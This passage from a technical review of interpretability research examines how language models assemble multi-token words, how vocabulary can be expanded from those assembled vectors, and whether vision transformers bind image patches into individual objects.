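If concept heads copy meanings, their output should not depend on the language of the word. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 2 one prompt to translate "child" from Spanish into Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", which suggests that the heads had carried over the meaning but not the output language.

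Another set, called function vector heads, which help a model work out its task from examples, had the opposite effect. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the original word but gave it in English. The two sets aren't completely separate, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also ranks first among function vector heads.

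Even when the model can express a representation in Chinese or Italian, the researchers expect it to lean towards English, the main language of the training text. They scored answers generously, accepting any listed synonym and any output that contained the right word.

In follow-up work, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads' weights to separate meaning from spelling. For each head, the product of its output matrix $O$ and its value matrix $V$ determines what the head extracts from a hidden state. The researchers added up these products for the top 80 concept heads:

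$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{top 80}} O_h V_h$$

They multiplied the last-token states of words by $L$ and tested analogies. For example, the vector for Athens minus Greece plus China should be closest to Beijing. This worked in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the raw states. The same sum over token heads worked better for changes of form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which should give "dancing". Each answer only had to be the closest among the words in the same task, which is much easier than being the closest in the whole vocabulary.

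The result helps explain how a word's last token can support both translation and spelling. The token contains information about the word's meaning and written form, and different heads read each kind. The researchers could also reduce $L$ to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy, so these analogies need only a small part of the state.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used induction heads that Feucht's group had identified to study how Llama 2 repeats an item in phrases like the one in the paper's title. The heads attended most strongly to the repeated item when the wording around it was the same both times. This shows how the heads behave in a new setting, but it doesn't test the claim that there are two routes.

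Models seem to be worse at finding a passage by its meaning when it is far from the question. Oskin hid passages in long documents and asked about each one using either a word from the passage or only a description of it. Models found described passages about 95% of the time when the passages were near the question, but at most 16% at distances of 32,000 tokens or more. This held for every model tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Models could still find passages that shared a distinctive word with the question.

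### Turning the word back into tokens

To write "northeastern", Llama 2 has to produce `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` in four steps. Each step depends on which pieces the model has already written, so one vector that holds only the word's meaning isn't enough.

The late-layer "re-tokenization" neurons that Elhage and colleagues described seem to help turn an assembled word back into tokens. One responds to `st` and makes `rag` more likely, which helps write "stragglers" as `st | rag | glers`. Another responds to `n` and makes `app` more likely, as in `n | app | ies`. In effect, such a neuron combines the piece just written with the word the model is producing. These examples show which tokens a neuron makes more likely, but not how much the model depends on that neuron.

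The next-next token test gives some causal evidence about the same step. When a concept head's output makes `ax` more likely after `w`, information about the whole word has influenced the choice of a later piece. Reading a word back with Patchscopes also depends on this step, so some readouts may fail because the model did not spell out a word it had assembled.

Most work on factual recall avoids the problem by scoring only the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues, for instance, accept `Wash` for "Washington". Their results show how a model produces the first token of an answer, but not how it completes the word.

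The paraphrasing experiment suggests that when the exact words are in the text, token heads can supply them piece by piece. Without these heads, the model still has the meaning but may express it in different words.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

If a model already represents a word as one vector, it could in principle receive the word as one token. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method for this and tested it on Llama 2 7B. A new token needs an input embedding $e$, which the model receives when the word appears, and an output embedding $u$, which it uses to predict the word. The method builds both embeddings from the assembled vector.

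First, the researchers run the model on the word and use Patchscopes to read the last token's state at every layer. They keep the state $r$ from the earliest layer $\ell$ at which the model can repeat the whole word. If no layer works, they leave the word out.

Next, they convert $r$ into the form of an embedding. A hidden state from layer $\ell$ isn't in the same format as an input or output embedding, so they fit two linear maps, $T_{\ell,E}$ and $T_{\ell,U}$. The maps rotate the layer's states for existing single tokens onto those tokens' embeddings as closely as possible. Applying them to the new word gives first versions of its two embeddings:

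$$\hat e = T_{\ell,E}\, r, \qquad \hat u = T_{\ell,U}\, r$$

Last, they adjust these versions with two further matrices, $W_E$ and $W_U$, which start at zero:

$$e = \hat e + W_E\,\hat e, \qquad u = \hat u + W_U\,\hat u$$

They train only these two matrices, for up to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and freeze all of the model's original weights. The paper calls the method "finetuning-free", which is true only of the original weights. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the two matrices have about 34 million entries, roughly 0.5% of the model's size.

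The researchers compared the result with the original model and with a simpler expansion that starts from the average of the pieces' embeddings. The table gives the share of correct next-token predictions. For new words, predicting either the new token or the first of the old pieces counts as correct.

| Text | Predictions counted | Original model | Average of pieces | Assembled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
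| WikiText-103 (English) | all | 0.522 | 0.473 | 0.519 |
| WikiText-103 (English) | new words | 0.322 | 0.178 | 0.284 |
| PubMed abstracts | all | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| PubMed abstracts | new words | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.259 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | all | 0.535 | 0.211 | 0.532 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | new words | 0.413 | 0.119 | 0.414 |

The texts needed 10.5–14.5% fewer tokens. Accuracy on the new words fell by about four percentage points in English and two in PubMed abstracts. Overall accuracy, which includes many predictions that don't involve a new word, hardly changed.

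In English, the expanded model predicted the new token correctly 17.1% of the time, and in a further 11.3% of cases it predicted the first piece of the old spelling. One likely reason is that a first piece like `_n` can begin many words, so the model can give it a high probability without favouring any one word. In Arabic, nearly all the correct predictions were new tokens (40.2% out of 41.4%). The Arabic words were also easier, because the researchers added only those that occurred at least 50 times, whereas one occurrence was enough for WikiText-103.

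They chose the new words from the test texts, which probably makes the saving in tokens larger than it would be on fresh text.

### Scripts that tokenizers split heavily

A saving of 10–15% matters less in English than in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into many pieces. Mehta and colleagues counted the tokens Qwen3-30B-A3B needs for the same sentences in 111 languages. Hindi needs about 4.5 times as many as English, Gujarati 6.8 times, Burmese 9 times and Odia nearly 10 times, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. Users of these languages who pay by the token pay several times as much for the same content and wait longer for it.

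The researchers tested Kaplan's method in fourteen languages with one change. After adding the new words, they trained the embeddings directly instead of training two shared matrices. For most languages in non-Latin scripts, starting from the assembled vectors gave better results on topic classification and reading comprehension than the other starting points they tried. The gain was around 20 points in several languages.

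Averaging the pieces worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet, including English. This seems to contradict the table above, where averaging did much worse in English. The difference in training may explain it, because a model that can change each embedding separately depends less on the embeddings' initial values. The tasks also differ, and a model can classify a text's topic without predicting each next word.

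The method worked poorly for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. This is expected if the vector contains what the model has learned about a word, since there would be little to extract for words the model has learned little about.

Another limit is that the method can add only whole words that occur in the sample text, which reduces how many tokens it saves. Mehta and colleagues developed FragMend, which also adds the partial words that a model forms while assembling a full word, like the "Lay" in "Layla". With a sample of 1,000 text sequences, FragMend added two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method and saved up to three times as many tokens. In Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, its accuracy was no lower than when only whole words were added.

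Adding entries to a vocabulary can increase the number of tokens in a text, because common software applies newly added tokens before the usual merges. If "development" is normally `deve | lop | ment`, adding `elop` can turn it into `de | v | elop | ment`, which is one token longer. FragMend therefore leaves out entries of fewer than three characters. This filter raised reading comprehension scores from 55.0 to 68.2 for Gujarati and from 49.0 to 62.5 for Odia, with almost no loss in token savings.

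The usual way to expand a vocabulary is to add the most frequent combinations of tokens. Choosing words that the model could already repeat from one vector gave a better balance between accuracy and token savings, even when the researchers discarded that vector and started from the average of the pieces' vectors. Knowing which words a model can assemble is evidently useful in itself, but this part of the improvement is not evidence about the quality of the assembled vectors.

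### Can the vector take the place of the word?

The vocabulary experiments by Kaplan and colleagues give the most direct evidence of what an assembled word can be used for, because the model receives only the new embedding of an added word, never its original pieces. The extra training can't explain the result, because the fitted maps and trained matrices are linear and shared by all words taken from the same layer, so they can't store anything about an individual word. Whatever distinguishes one new word from another must already be in $r$. The averaged embeddings went through the same training and did much worse, so $r$ contains usable information about the word that the average of its pieces lacks.

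The vector is an imperfect replacement, since accuracy falls on new English words. The method adds only words that passed the Patchscopes test, so its success may not extend to words that fail. Next-token accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the model can still spell or define an added word, since the model no longer receives that word's subword tokens.

In an unmodified model, later tokens can still attend to any of a word's pieces. Geva and colleagues measured how much these pieces matter in GPT-2 XL by limiting what the last position of a factual prompt could attend to. Normally, at least one attention layer at that position retrieved the model's answer in 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the last token of the name reduced this to 37.7%, and blocking the rest of the name as well reduced it only to 30.2%. The last token therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total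 drop, and the earlier tokens contribute a little that the last token doesn't.

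## Do vision transformers group patches into objects?

A vision transformer receives an image as a grid of patches, and most objects cover many of them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used images of 518 by 518 pixels, divided into 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A zebra that fills a tenth of such an image covers about 137 patches. Some show only stripes, while others show a hoof or the edge of an ear. To treat the zebra as one thing, the model has to represent that these patches belong together, which psychologists call object binding.

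A second zebra makes the task much harder. The model can't group patches by appearance alone, because one zebra's stripes look more like the other's stripes than like its own hooves. It can't rely on closeness either, since one zebra's head may be right in front of the other's back. A vision transformer also has no obvious place to store the whole object. A language model can combine a word's tokens at the last one, but in a vision transformer every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on. Li and colleagues therefore looked for binding in pairs of patches rather than at a single position.

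### Four training methods

The models in these studies have similar architectures but learned from different tasks:

- DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are later versions trained on far more images.
- CLIP learns to match images with their captions.
- Supervised models learn to predict the label of the main object in each photograph, usually from the ImageNet collection.
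- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, learns to reconstruct an image after most of its patches have been hidden.

None of these tasks specifies which patches make up an object. Li and colleagues think that three of them could still encourage binding, because different crops often show the same objects, and captions and labels name objects. Binding is less obviously useful for MAE, since nearby colours and textures already help to fill in a missing patch.

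### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues call the property they looked for IsSameObject. It is a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that two patches belong to the same object. They trained several probes to predict it from the hidden states $x$ and $y$ of two patches, using ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. Three of the probes were

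$$\text{linear:}\quad \sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

$$\text{quadratic:}\quad \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

$$\text{class-based:}\quad p^\top q = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The linear probe gives each patch a number of its own and adds the two. The quadratic probe projects both hidden states into a smaller space and takes the dot product of the results. To make the order of the patches irrelevant, $W_2$ is the same as $W_1$ except that some rows have the opposite sign.

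The class-based probe turns the hidden states of two patches into class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, and scores the pair by their dot product. If one patch is 90% likely to show a car and 10% a boat, and the other 80% and 20%, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The score would be just as high if the patches were on two different cars.

In DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, the quadratic probe did best from the middle layers on. Because it outperformed the linear probe, Li and colleagues infer that the model stores IsSameObject in a quadratic form, much like the comparison of queries and keys in attention. But the linear probe could not have worked well however the model stores this information, because it has the same limitation as the linear step in the Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan example. If it accepts a pair of patches from one zebra and a pair from another, it must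 also accept at least one pair that mixes the two animals. Even if every hidden state contained a label for its object, a probe would still need a nonlinear step to check whether two labels match.

The advantage over the class-based probe is more informative, because it shows that the hidden states contain something useful besides class. This could be which individual object the patch belongs to, or it could be the patch's position. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict a patch's coordinates from its hidden state, and that its error rose markedly only at layer 21. Two neighbouring car patches usually belong to the same car, so a probe that combined class with position would beat one that used class alone.

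A quadratic probe that could only multiply each dimension of $x$ by the same dimension of $y$ did worse than the full quadratic probe, so the information is spread over combinations of dimensions. Cosine similarity between the hidden states also did worse than the full probe.

### Accuracy for each training method

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The third column of the table shows how much of the remaining 27.4% the quadratic probe got right.

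| Model | Best accuracy | Baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 78% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 42% | 39% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 65% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 13% |

Model size made little difference. The smallest DINOv2 reached 86.7% and the largest 88.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on the training task and doesn't come automatically with the architecture.

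The comparison favours DINOv2 somewhat. DINOv2 received the whole 518-pixel image, but CLIP normally takes 224-pixel images, so the researchers cut the image into windows of that size. An object that crossed the edge of a window reached CLIP in separate pieces. This can't easily explain MAE's result, since CLIP did much better despite the same kind of handicap. A rule with one threshold for the distance between two patch embeddings scored 77.16%, slightly more than the trained probe on MAE.

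### Is MAE really worse at binding?

The training methods rank differently on other tests. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on synthetic images of two identical blobs placed close together. Its accuracy was 99.0% for MAE and 98.7% for DINOv2, compared with 95.5% for a supervised model and 91.3% for CLIP. MAE can therefore represent which patches belong together, at least for simple shapes.

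The same is true of photographs with several objects of one class. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023) grouped patches by the similarity of their attention keys and checked how well the groups matched real objects. In COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, average recall on images with two objects of the same class was 8.6% for MAE and 5.9% for DINO. With a single object of a class, DINO did better, at 21.0% to MAE's 16.8%. The researchers suggest that DINO's features are more closely tied to meaning, so they tend to merge two objects of one kind, while MAE's divide an image more by location.

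*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its patch features locate objects without labels better than those of its predecessors. The method it used works best when a scene has one prominent object, so this improvement doesn't necessarily mean the features are better at telling two objects apart.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, gave models and people a similar task, in which they judged whether two dots on a COCO photograph were on the same object. They matched the distances between dots so that closeness alone could not give the answer. A small network trained to answer from the last layer's features was right 91.9% of the time for DINOv3, 89.0% for DINOv2 and 80.7% for MAE, but only 70.6–72.2% for supervised transformers. This reverses the order of MAE and the supervised model in Li's table. One likely reason is that Adeli and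 colleagues used only the last layer, while Li and colleagues found the supervised model's best layer at 39% of its depth.

Li's probe scores only 76.3% on MAE, so it finds little evidence of object grouping in ordinary scenes. MAE may still separate objects, because a different readout or kind of image can suggest that it does.

### Splitting off a binding part

If the model marks which patches belong together, the mark should be separable from what each patch looks like. Li and colleagues assume that each hidden state is a sum,

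$$h(x) = f(x) + b(x)$$

in which the feature part $f$ holds things like texture and shape, and the binding part $b$ holds the information about which other patches belong to the same object. To isolate $b$, they consider two identical objects in one image. The left headlight of car A looks exactly like the left headlight of car B, so the feature parts should nearly cancel:

$$h(x_A) - h(x_B) \approx b(x_A) - b(x_B)$$

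Li and colleagues pasted four identical red cars into an image, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They then subtracted car A's patch hidden states from those of the matching patches in the other three cars. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, in just three dimensions. The researchers take this as evidence that binding occupies a small subspace of the hidden state.

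Position alone could produce the three clusters. Every patch of car B is shifted from its counterpart in car A by the same amount. If the hidden states encode position in a roughly linear way, subtracting the hidden states of matching patches gives nearly the same vector for every pair, so the clusters would appear even if the model hadn't grouped anything. The researchers assign any difference in position to the binding part. They also prove that only position can separate two identical patches at the start, so position must have some role. But the clusters can't show whether the model has turned position into a label for each car.

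Photographs rarely contain identical objects, so for other images Li and colleagues used the quadratic probe to compute the binding part as $b(x) = h(x)^\top W$, where $W$ is the probe's full matrix.

They also followed the probe's predictions through the layers on an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe gave high scores to patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it separated the individual objects, and in the later layers it grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, the scores between the two cars stayed close to 0 before layer 12, then gradually rose, and were strongly concentrated at 1 in the last layer. The probe's overall accuracy is highest, at 90.2%, around layer 18, where it has already begun to group the two cars together, so this figure doesn't measure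 how well the model tells individuals apart.

### Does the model use the signal?

On the image with two cars and a boat, Li and colleagues compared the IsSameObject score of each pair of patches with the attention between them in the next layer. In the middle layers the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the score accounts for about 3–4% of the variation in attention. The researchers conclude that the model uses the signal to direct attention. The correlation is too weak to support this by itself, and nearby patches could attend to each other for other reasons.

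They also shuffled the binding parts among an image's patches at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then trained new output layers to divide the image into classes (semantic segmentation) or individual objects (instance segmentation). The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in percent, and the model's error on DINO's training task.

| | No shuffling | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
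|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, classes | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 |
| Overlap, individual objects | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 |
| DINO training error | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

Shuffling reduced overlap by about a fifth when separating individual objects, but only by about a ninth when separating classes, as expected if the shuffled part contains information about individual objects. Training error also rose, which suggests that this part of the hidden state is useful for the task DINO was trained on.

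But the experiment has no control that shuffles a different part of the hidden state by the same amount. If the probe's matrix also picks up position or class information, shuffling moves that information too, and losing either kind would make segmentation worse. A more precise control would shuffle binding parts only among patches of the same object. Each patch would still have a binding part from its own object, so any remaining damage to segmentation would have to come from something other than object membership.

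In the reverse experiment, the researchers used human-drawn outlines to replace each patch's binding part with the average over its object. The overlap for individual objects rose from 35.14 to 37.02, and the overlap for classes fell slightly, to 43.59. The improvement is weak evidence about the model, because the averaging gives the output layers part of the right answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. Their experiments show that the directions found by the probe matter, but don't establish that this is because they represent objects.

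### A signal that fades with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, proposes a different interpretation of the same kind of probe. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can reach a high average accuracy without ever linking the far ends of a large object. Singal therefore took only pairs from the same object and measured how the predicted probability of "same" changes with the distance $d$ between them, counted in patches. The results fit the curve

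$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term shrinks with distance, and $\lambda$ sets how fast. The second term, $c$, stays the same however far apart the patches are. For an early layer of DINOv3 on COCO, $\lambda$ is about 5.5 patches and $c$ is about 0.43. The next table uses these values, with $a$ set to 0.37 so that the curve gives 0.69 at a distance of two patches.

| Distance in patches | Fading term | Predicted probability of "same" |
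|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 5.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The fading term halves about every four patches. For pairs of patches within one object, Singal measured an average probe score of 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. So for two distant parts of one object, the average score is slightly closer to "different" than to "same".

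On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. Distance between the patches seems to be the main reason. In DINOv3, the probe gave the nearest pairs a probability of 0.74 whatever the size of the object, but on the largest objects this fell to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. The patches of the smallest objects are nearly always neighbours, so a probe that linked all neighbouring patches would do just as well on them.

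Singal found the same decline with three kinds of probe, and in CLIP as well as DINO. In CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 and $c$ about 0.42. MAE's signal was close to chance in the one layer tested, so there was little signal that could decline.

The decline by itself is weak evidence against object binding, and Singal calls it "close to expected", since nearby patches tend to have similar features. The training pairs may also contribute to the decline. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs but did not match their distances, so all three probes could learn that distant patches are less likely to belong together. A good probe would use that rule wherever the evidence for an object was unclear.

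The fitted length $\lambda$ changes between layers, so 5.5 patches is not a fixed limit of the model. Halfway through DINOv3, $\lambda$ was 15.0 and the floor was only 0.07. In DINOv2, the floor fell from 0.53 in an early layer to nearly zero at the output, while $\lambda$ grew to 15.7. Singal warns that the fitted lengths are unreliable, especially in the intermediate layers.

Distance affects people too. In the experiment by Adeli and colleagues, participants averaged 90% accuracy but took longer to respond when two dots on the same object were further apart. Distance made little difference for dots on different objects. This suggests that a system can represent whole objects and still link their distant parts less easily, although a slower response is not the same as a lower probability.

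### Two objects of one class

Singal's results on class more strongly challenge the idea that the probe detects individual objects. The probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to identify two patches as coming from different objects when those objects were of the same class. The gap was 12.6 points after Singal matched the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching the objects for size. On COCO, it was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 for objects of fewer than 24 patches.

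Singal also tested a classifier that used only the cosine similarity of the two hidden states. Its gap was 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, less than half the trained probe's gap. Singal concludes that the trained probe detects a relation that cosine similarity doesn't capture. That is probably right, but the relation seems to involve class, since the larger gap means more confusion between objects of the same class. Part of the difference may also come from overall accuracy. A classifier that only guesses has no gap, so a weaker classifier tends to have a smaller one.

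Singal interprets the probe as combining local coherence, which fades with distance, and a weaker signal for class, which doesn't. The evidence linking the floor to class is thin, because it rests on the two quantities rising and falling together over four layers in each model. But the interpretation explains why the probe easily separates distant or different-looking objects and has more trouble with two zebras side by side. It also fits Li's result that the identical cars merge in later layers.

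Singal also found that the probe links a part, such as a handle, to the rest of its mug as readily as it links two patches of the mug. Partly hidden and fully visible objects bound almost equally well when Singal matched them for size. Without that matching, the partly hidden objects appeared to bind 8–10 points better.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that overlap does matter, but they instead measured whether a model represents which features go together, such as a colour and a shape. The share of this information that they could read from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as they lowered the camera in synthetic scenes so that objects hid more of one another. Lowering the camera may also change how large the objects appear, which Singal controlled for.

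In another test, with 18 coloured shapes per image, Huang and colleagues could use a probe to read 92.2% of the information from the full set of patches, but only 48.5% from the single token that summarises the image. The probe could do well on the patches even if the model didn't group them, because one patch on a red circle can contain both "red" and "circle", and the probe only has to find that patch.

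### Testing for individuals directly

To decide between the two interpretations, a test has to control for both distance and class. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Objects as Addresses* by comparing pairs of patches from the same object with pairs from two objects of the same class in the same image. They also matched the pairs by direction and distance. For example, if two patches on one zebra were three patches apart horizontally and one vertically, they included a pair across two zebras with the same offset. Before matching, distance alone separated the two kinds of pair with an AUROC of 0.79 on COCO, so a score that high could come entirely from distance. After matching, distance did no better than chance.

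The researchers then compared patches by the similarity of their hidden states, and by the queries, keys, values and attention weights of individual heads. They chose the best layer and head for each measure on one set of images and tested them on another. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for five of the eight models.

| Model | Hidden states | Values | Best measure from queries, keys or attention |
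|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 |

When patch pairs are matched for distance and class, hidden states are only slightly more similar within an object than across two objects of the same class. This supports Singal's account of what similar features can reveal. But certain attention heads separate individual objects far better, and MAE's heads do so as well as any. The hidden-state scores use cosine similarity, so a trained probe like Li's might find more information about which object a patch belongs to. Running that probe on the matched pairs would test the 90.2% result most directly.

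What these heads have in common is where their patches attend. For each patch $i$, Sabri and colleagues averaged the positions $p_j$ that receive its attention, weighted by the attention $A_{ij}$:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

They call the result the patch's attention address. Patches on one object tend to share an address even if they look different. In COCO images of several people, the addresses in one DINOv2 attention head could distinguish a head and torso belonging to the same person from a head and torso belonging to different people with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for hidden states. When the researchers pasted two identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address. When they moved one copy, its address moved with it and the other copy's address hardly changed.

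An address is a location, so these heads use position to tell objects apart. Part of each query determines which region the head will attend to, and this part alone separates individuals well. When the researchers took this part from a different image, the score fell close to chance, so it depends on what the image contains and isn't just a fixed map.

The address-based heads were also in the tenth of DINOv2-Base's 12 layers, near the depth where Li's probe merges identical cars in the larger model. Attention in late layers can therefore keep two objects separate while the objects' hidden states become more alike.

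Tartaglini and Lepori removed class and appearance in another way, by making the two blobs in each image identical. To see what the outline adds, they tested the probe on images with the patches rotated or shuffled within each object. Accuracy for DINOv2 fell from 98.7% to 87.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Most of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on a continuous outline, and closeness is a likely source. The 11.5-point drop is evidence of grouping by shape, although some of it may occur because the probe never saw scrambled images in training.

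These results suggest that neither "individual objects" nor "local coherence plus class" fully describes how vision transformers group patches. Local coherence plus class fits much of what probes and similarity measures find in the hidden states, but the attention heads also contain information about individual objects that closeness and class can't explain. This information is far from complete, since even the best heads rank about one matched pair in five incorrectly.

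### Which attention heads cause the grouping?

Tartaglini and Lepori looked for heads that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when it continues the same outline. These heads were mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same ones responded to blobs, open curves and photographs. Replacing the outputs of the top five with averages often reduced the binding probe's accuracy more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each model, this effect was typically larger than for random heads. That is an easy test to pass with 12 layers, and the researchers call the result "somewhat preliminary".

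Sabri and colleagues intervened more precisely, on one head in DINOv2. In 215 images, they took the query of a patch on one person and replaced the part that determines the region with the same part from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved towards the second person. An equally large random change to the rest of the query left the attention mostly where it was. Later heads that distinguish individuals responded to the swap but still favoured the first person. The query therefore controls where this head attends, but the model has other information about which person the patch belongs to.

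The same part of the query can also sort a whole image into objects. Grouping patches by it scored 0.615 on 1,587 COCO scenes, where 1 is a perfect match with the true objects and 0 is what random grouping would give. Grouping by last-layer features scored only 0.289. The score ignores the background, which this method breaks into fragments. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) found that combining the similarities of queries, keys and values separates objects from the background, which is a different task from telling two objects apart.

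Adeli and colleagues trained supervised models to reproduce the pattern of similarities among DINOv3's patches while still classifying images. The models' accuracy on the two-dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points. This shows that the pattern helps a readout decide whether two patches belong together. But the two objects in the task can differ in class, so the result doesn't show that the pattern separates individual objects of the same class.

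The clearest effect of a single head on a model's output comes from work on a related question, which side of an outline belongs to the object. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, hid the notch in a dart-shaped figure and had BEiT, a model trained to fill in missing patches, complete the image. BEiT normally filled the notch to make a triangle, but it left the notch open when they reduced one first-layer head to 0.3 of its strength. No experiment has yet shown that editing the binding signal makes a model treat two objects as one in its final output.

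## Do the methods used on text carry over to images?

Tartaglini and Lepori describe their study of outlines as work on detokenization in vision models, and suggest that others apply language-model methods to the same problem. Those methods were built to study word recognition, in which a model maps pieces to a known type. Every "northeastern" on a page is the same word, so one entry in the inner lexicon can represent every occurrence. To group an object, a model must decide which pieces belong to that particular object. If a photograph shows two cats, a model that has marked every cat patch as "cat" has still not separated one cat from the other.

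This problem is rare with words because a word's tokens are consecutive. If a sentence contains "northeastern" twice, all the tokens of the first copy come before those of the second.

A single attention head can handle an object's category and its identity separately. *Objects as Addresses* found that in certain heads, queries and keys are better than values at telling two zebras apart, but values are better at showing a patch's category. The queries and keys, which determine where the head reads, therefore track the individual zebra, while the values it copies mostly carry information about zebras in general.

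### Binding IDs

Language models face something like the two-cat problem when a text describes two things of the same kind. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. It can't have stored these pairings in its weights, because they were invented for the passage.

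The researchers propose that the model adds a shared tag, called a binding ID, to the hidden states of words that belong together. For a country $a$ in pair number $k$, the hidden state is roughly

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ marks the pair. Names have a similar sum with tag vectors of their own. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

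To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over many passages, and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as it should if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the two names instead had the same effect. When they swapped both, each name again shared a tag with its original country, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. This recovery is the best evidence for the tags, because two edits that merely damaged the model would not have cancelled out.

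When the researchers altered the position encoding so that the two names effectively swapped places, the answers hardly changed, so the tag isn't simply a word's place in the text. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later tested nine models and found that tracking pairs by their order is reliable only near the beginning and end of the context. In the middle, the models depend more on two other mechanisms.

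Li and colleagues followed Feng and Steinhardt's work on text when they split a patch's hidden state into a feature part and a binding part. But the names and countries that Feng and Steinhardt used were single tokens, so the model didn't have to assemble them before linking them. In an image, the model must also find the units that it links.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for similar tags in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Such models pass an image through a vision transformer, convert the resulting patch vectors into language-model inputs, and place them before the text. The researchers showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one. They then exchanged the average difference between the attention keys at two grid positions. Doing this in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the other object's colour with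 an effectiveness of 93–99%.

They call these tags position IDs because each one stands for a location in the image. Location seems to play much of the role in images that a more abstract tag plays in text. But the grid made the experiment easier than the two-cat problem, because the researchers chose which four patches each object covered and so knew the grouping in advance.

### What text has and images lack

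In text, spaces mark most word boundaries, so researchers know which tokens a model ought to combine. For photographs, people have to draw the outlines of objects and decide whether, say, a handle counts as part of a mug. With text, researchers can also decode a hidden state into tokens from the vocabulary, and they can use the single-token form that many words have as an example of a successful result.

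The biggest difficulty is that an object in an image has no last token, so researchers don't know where to look for the representation of the whole object. Because attention runs in both directions, a vision transformer could represent a cat at every patch the cat covers, at just one of them, across several with no single patch containing the full representation, or even somewhere outside the cat.

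Researchers have looked for such outside storage in the background. In many vision transformers, a few patches, mostly in plain areas of the image, have unusually long vectors. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced these to a small set of neurons and moved the long vectors to other patches by activating those neurons there. The paper cites the view that the model stores information about the whole image in these patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) gave models extra tokens, called registers, to take over this role.

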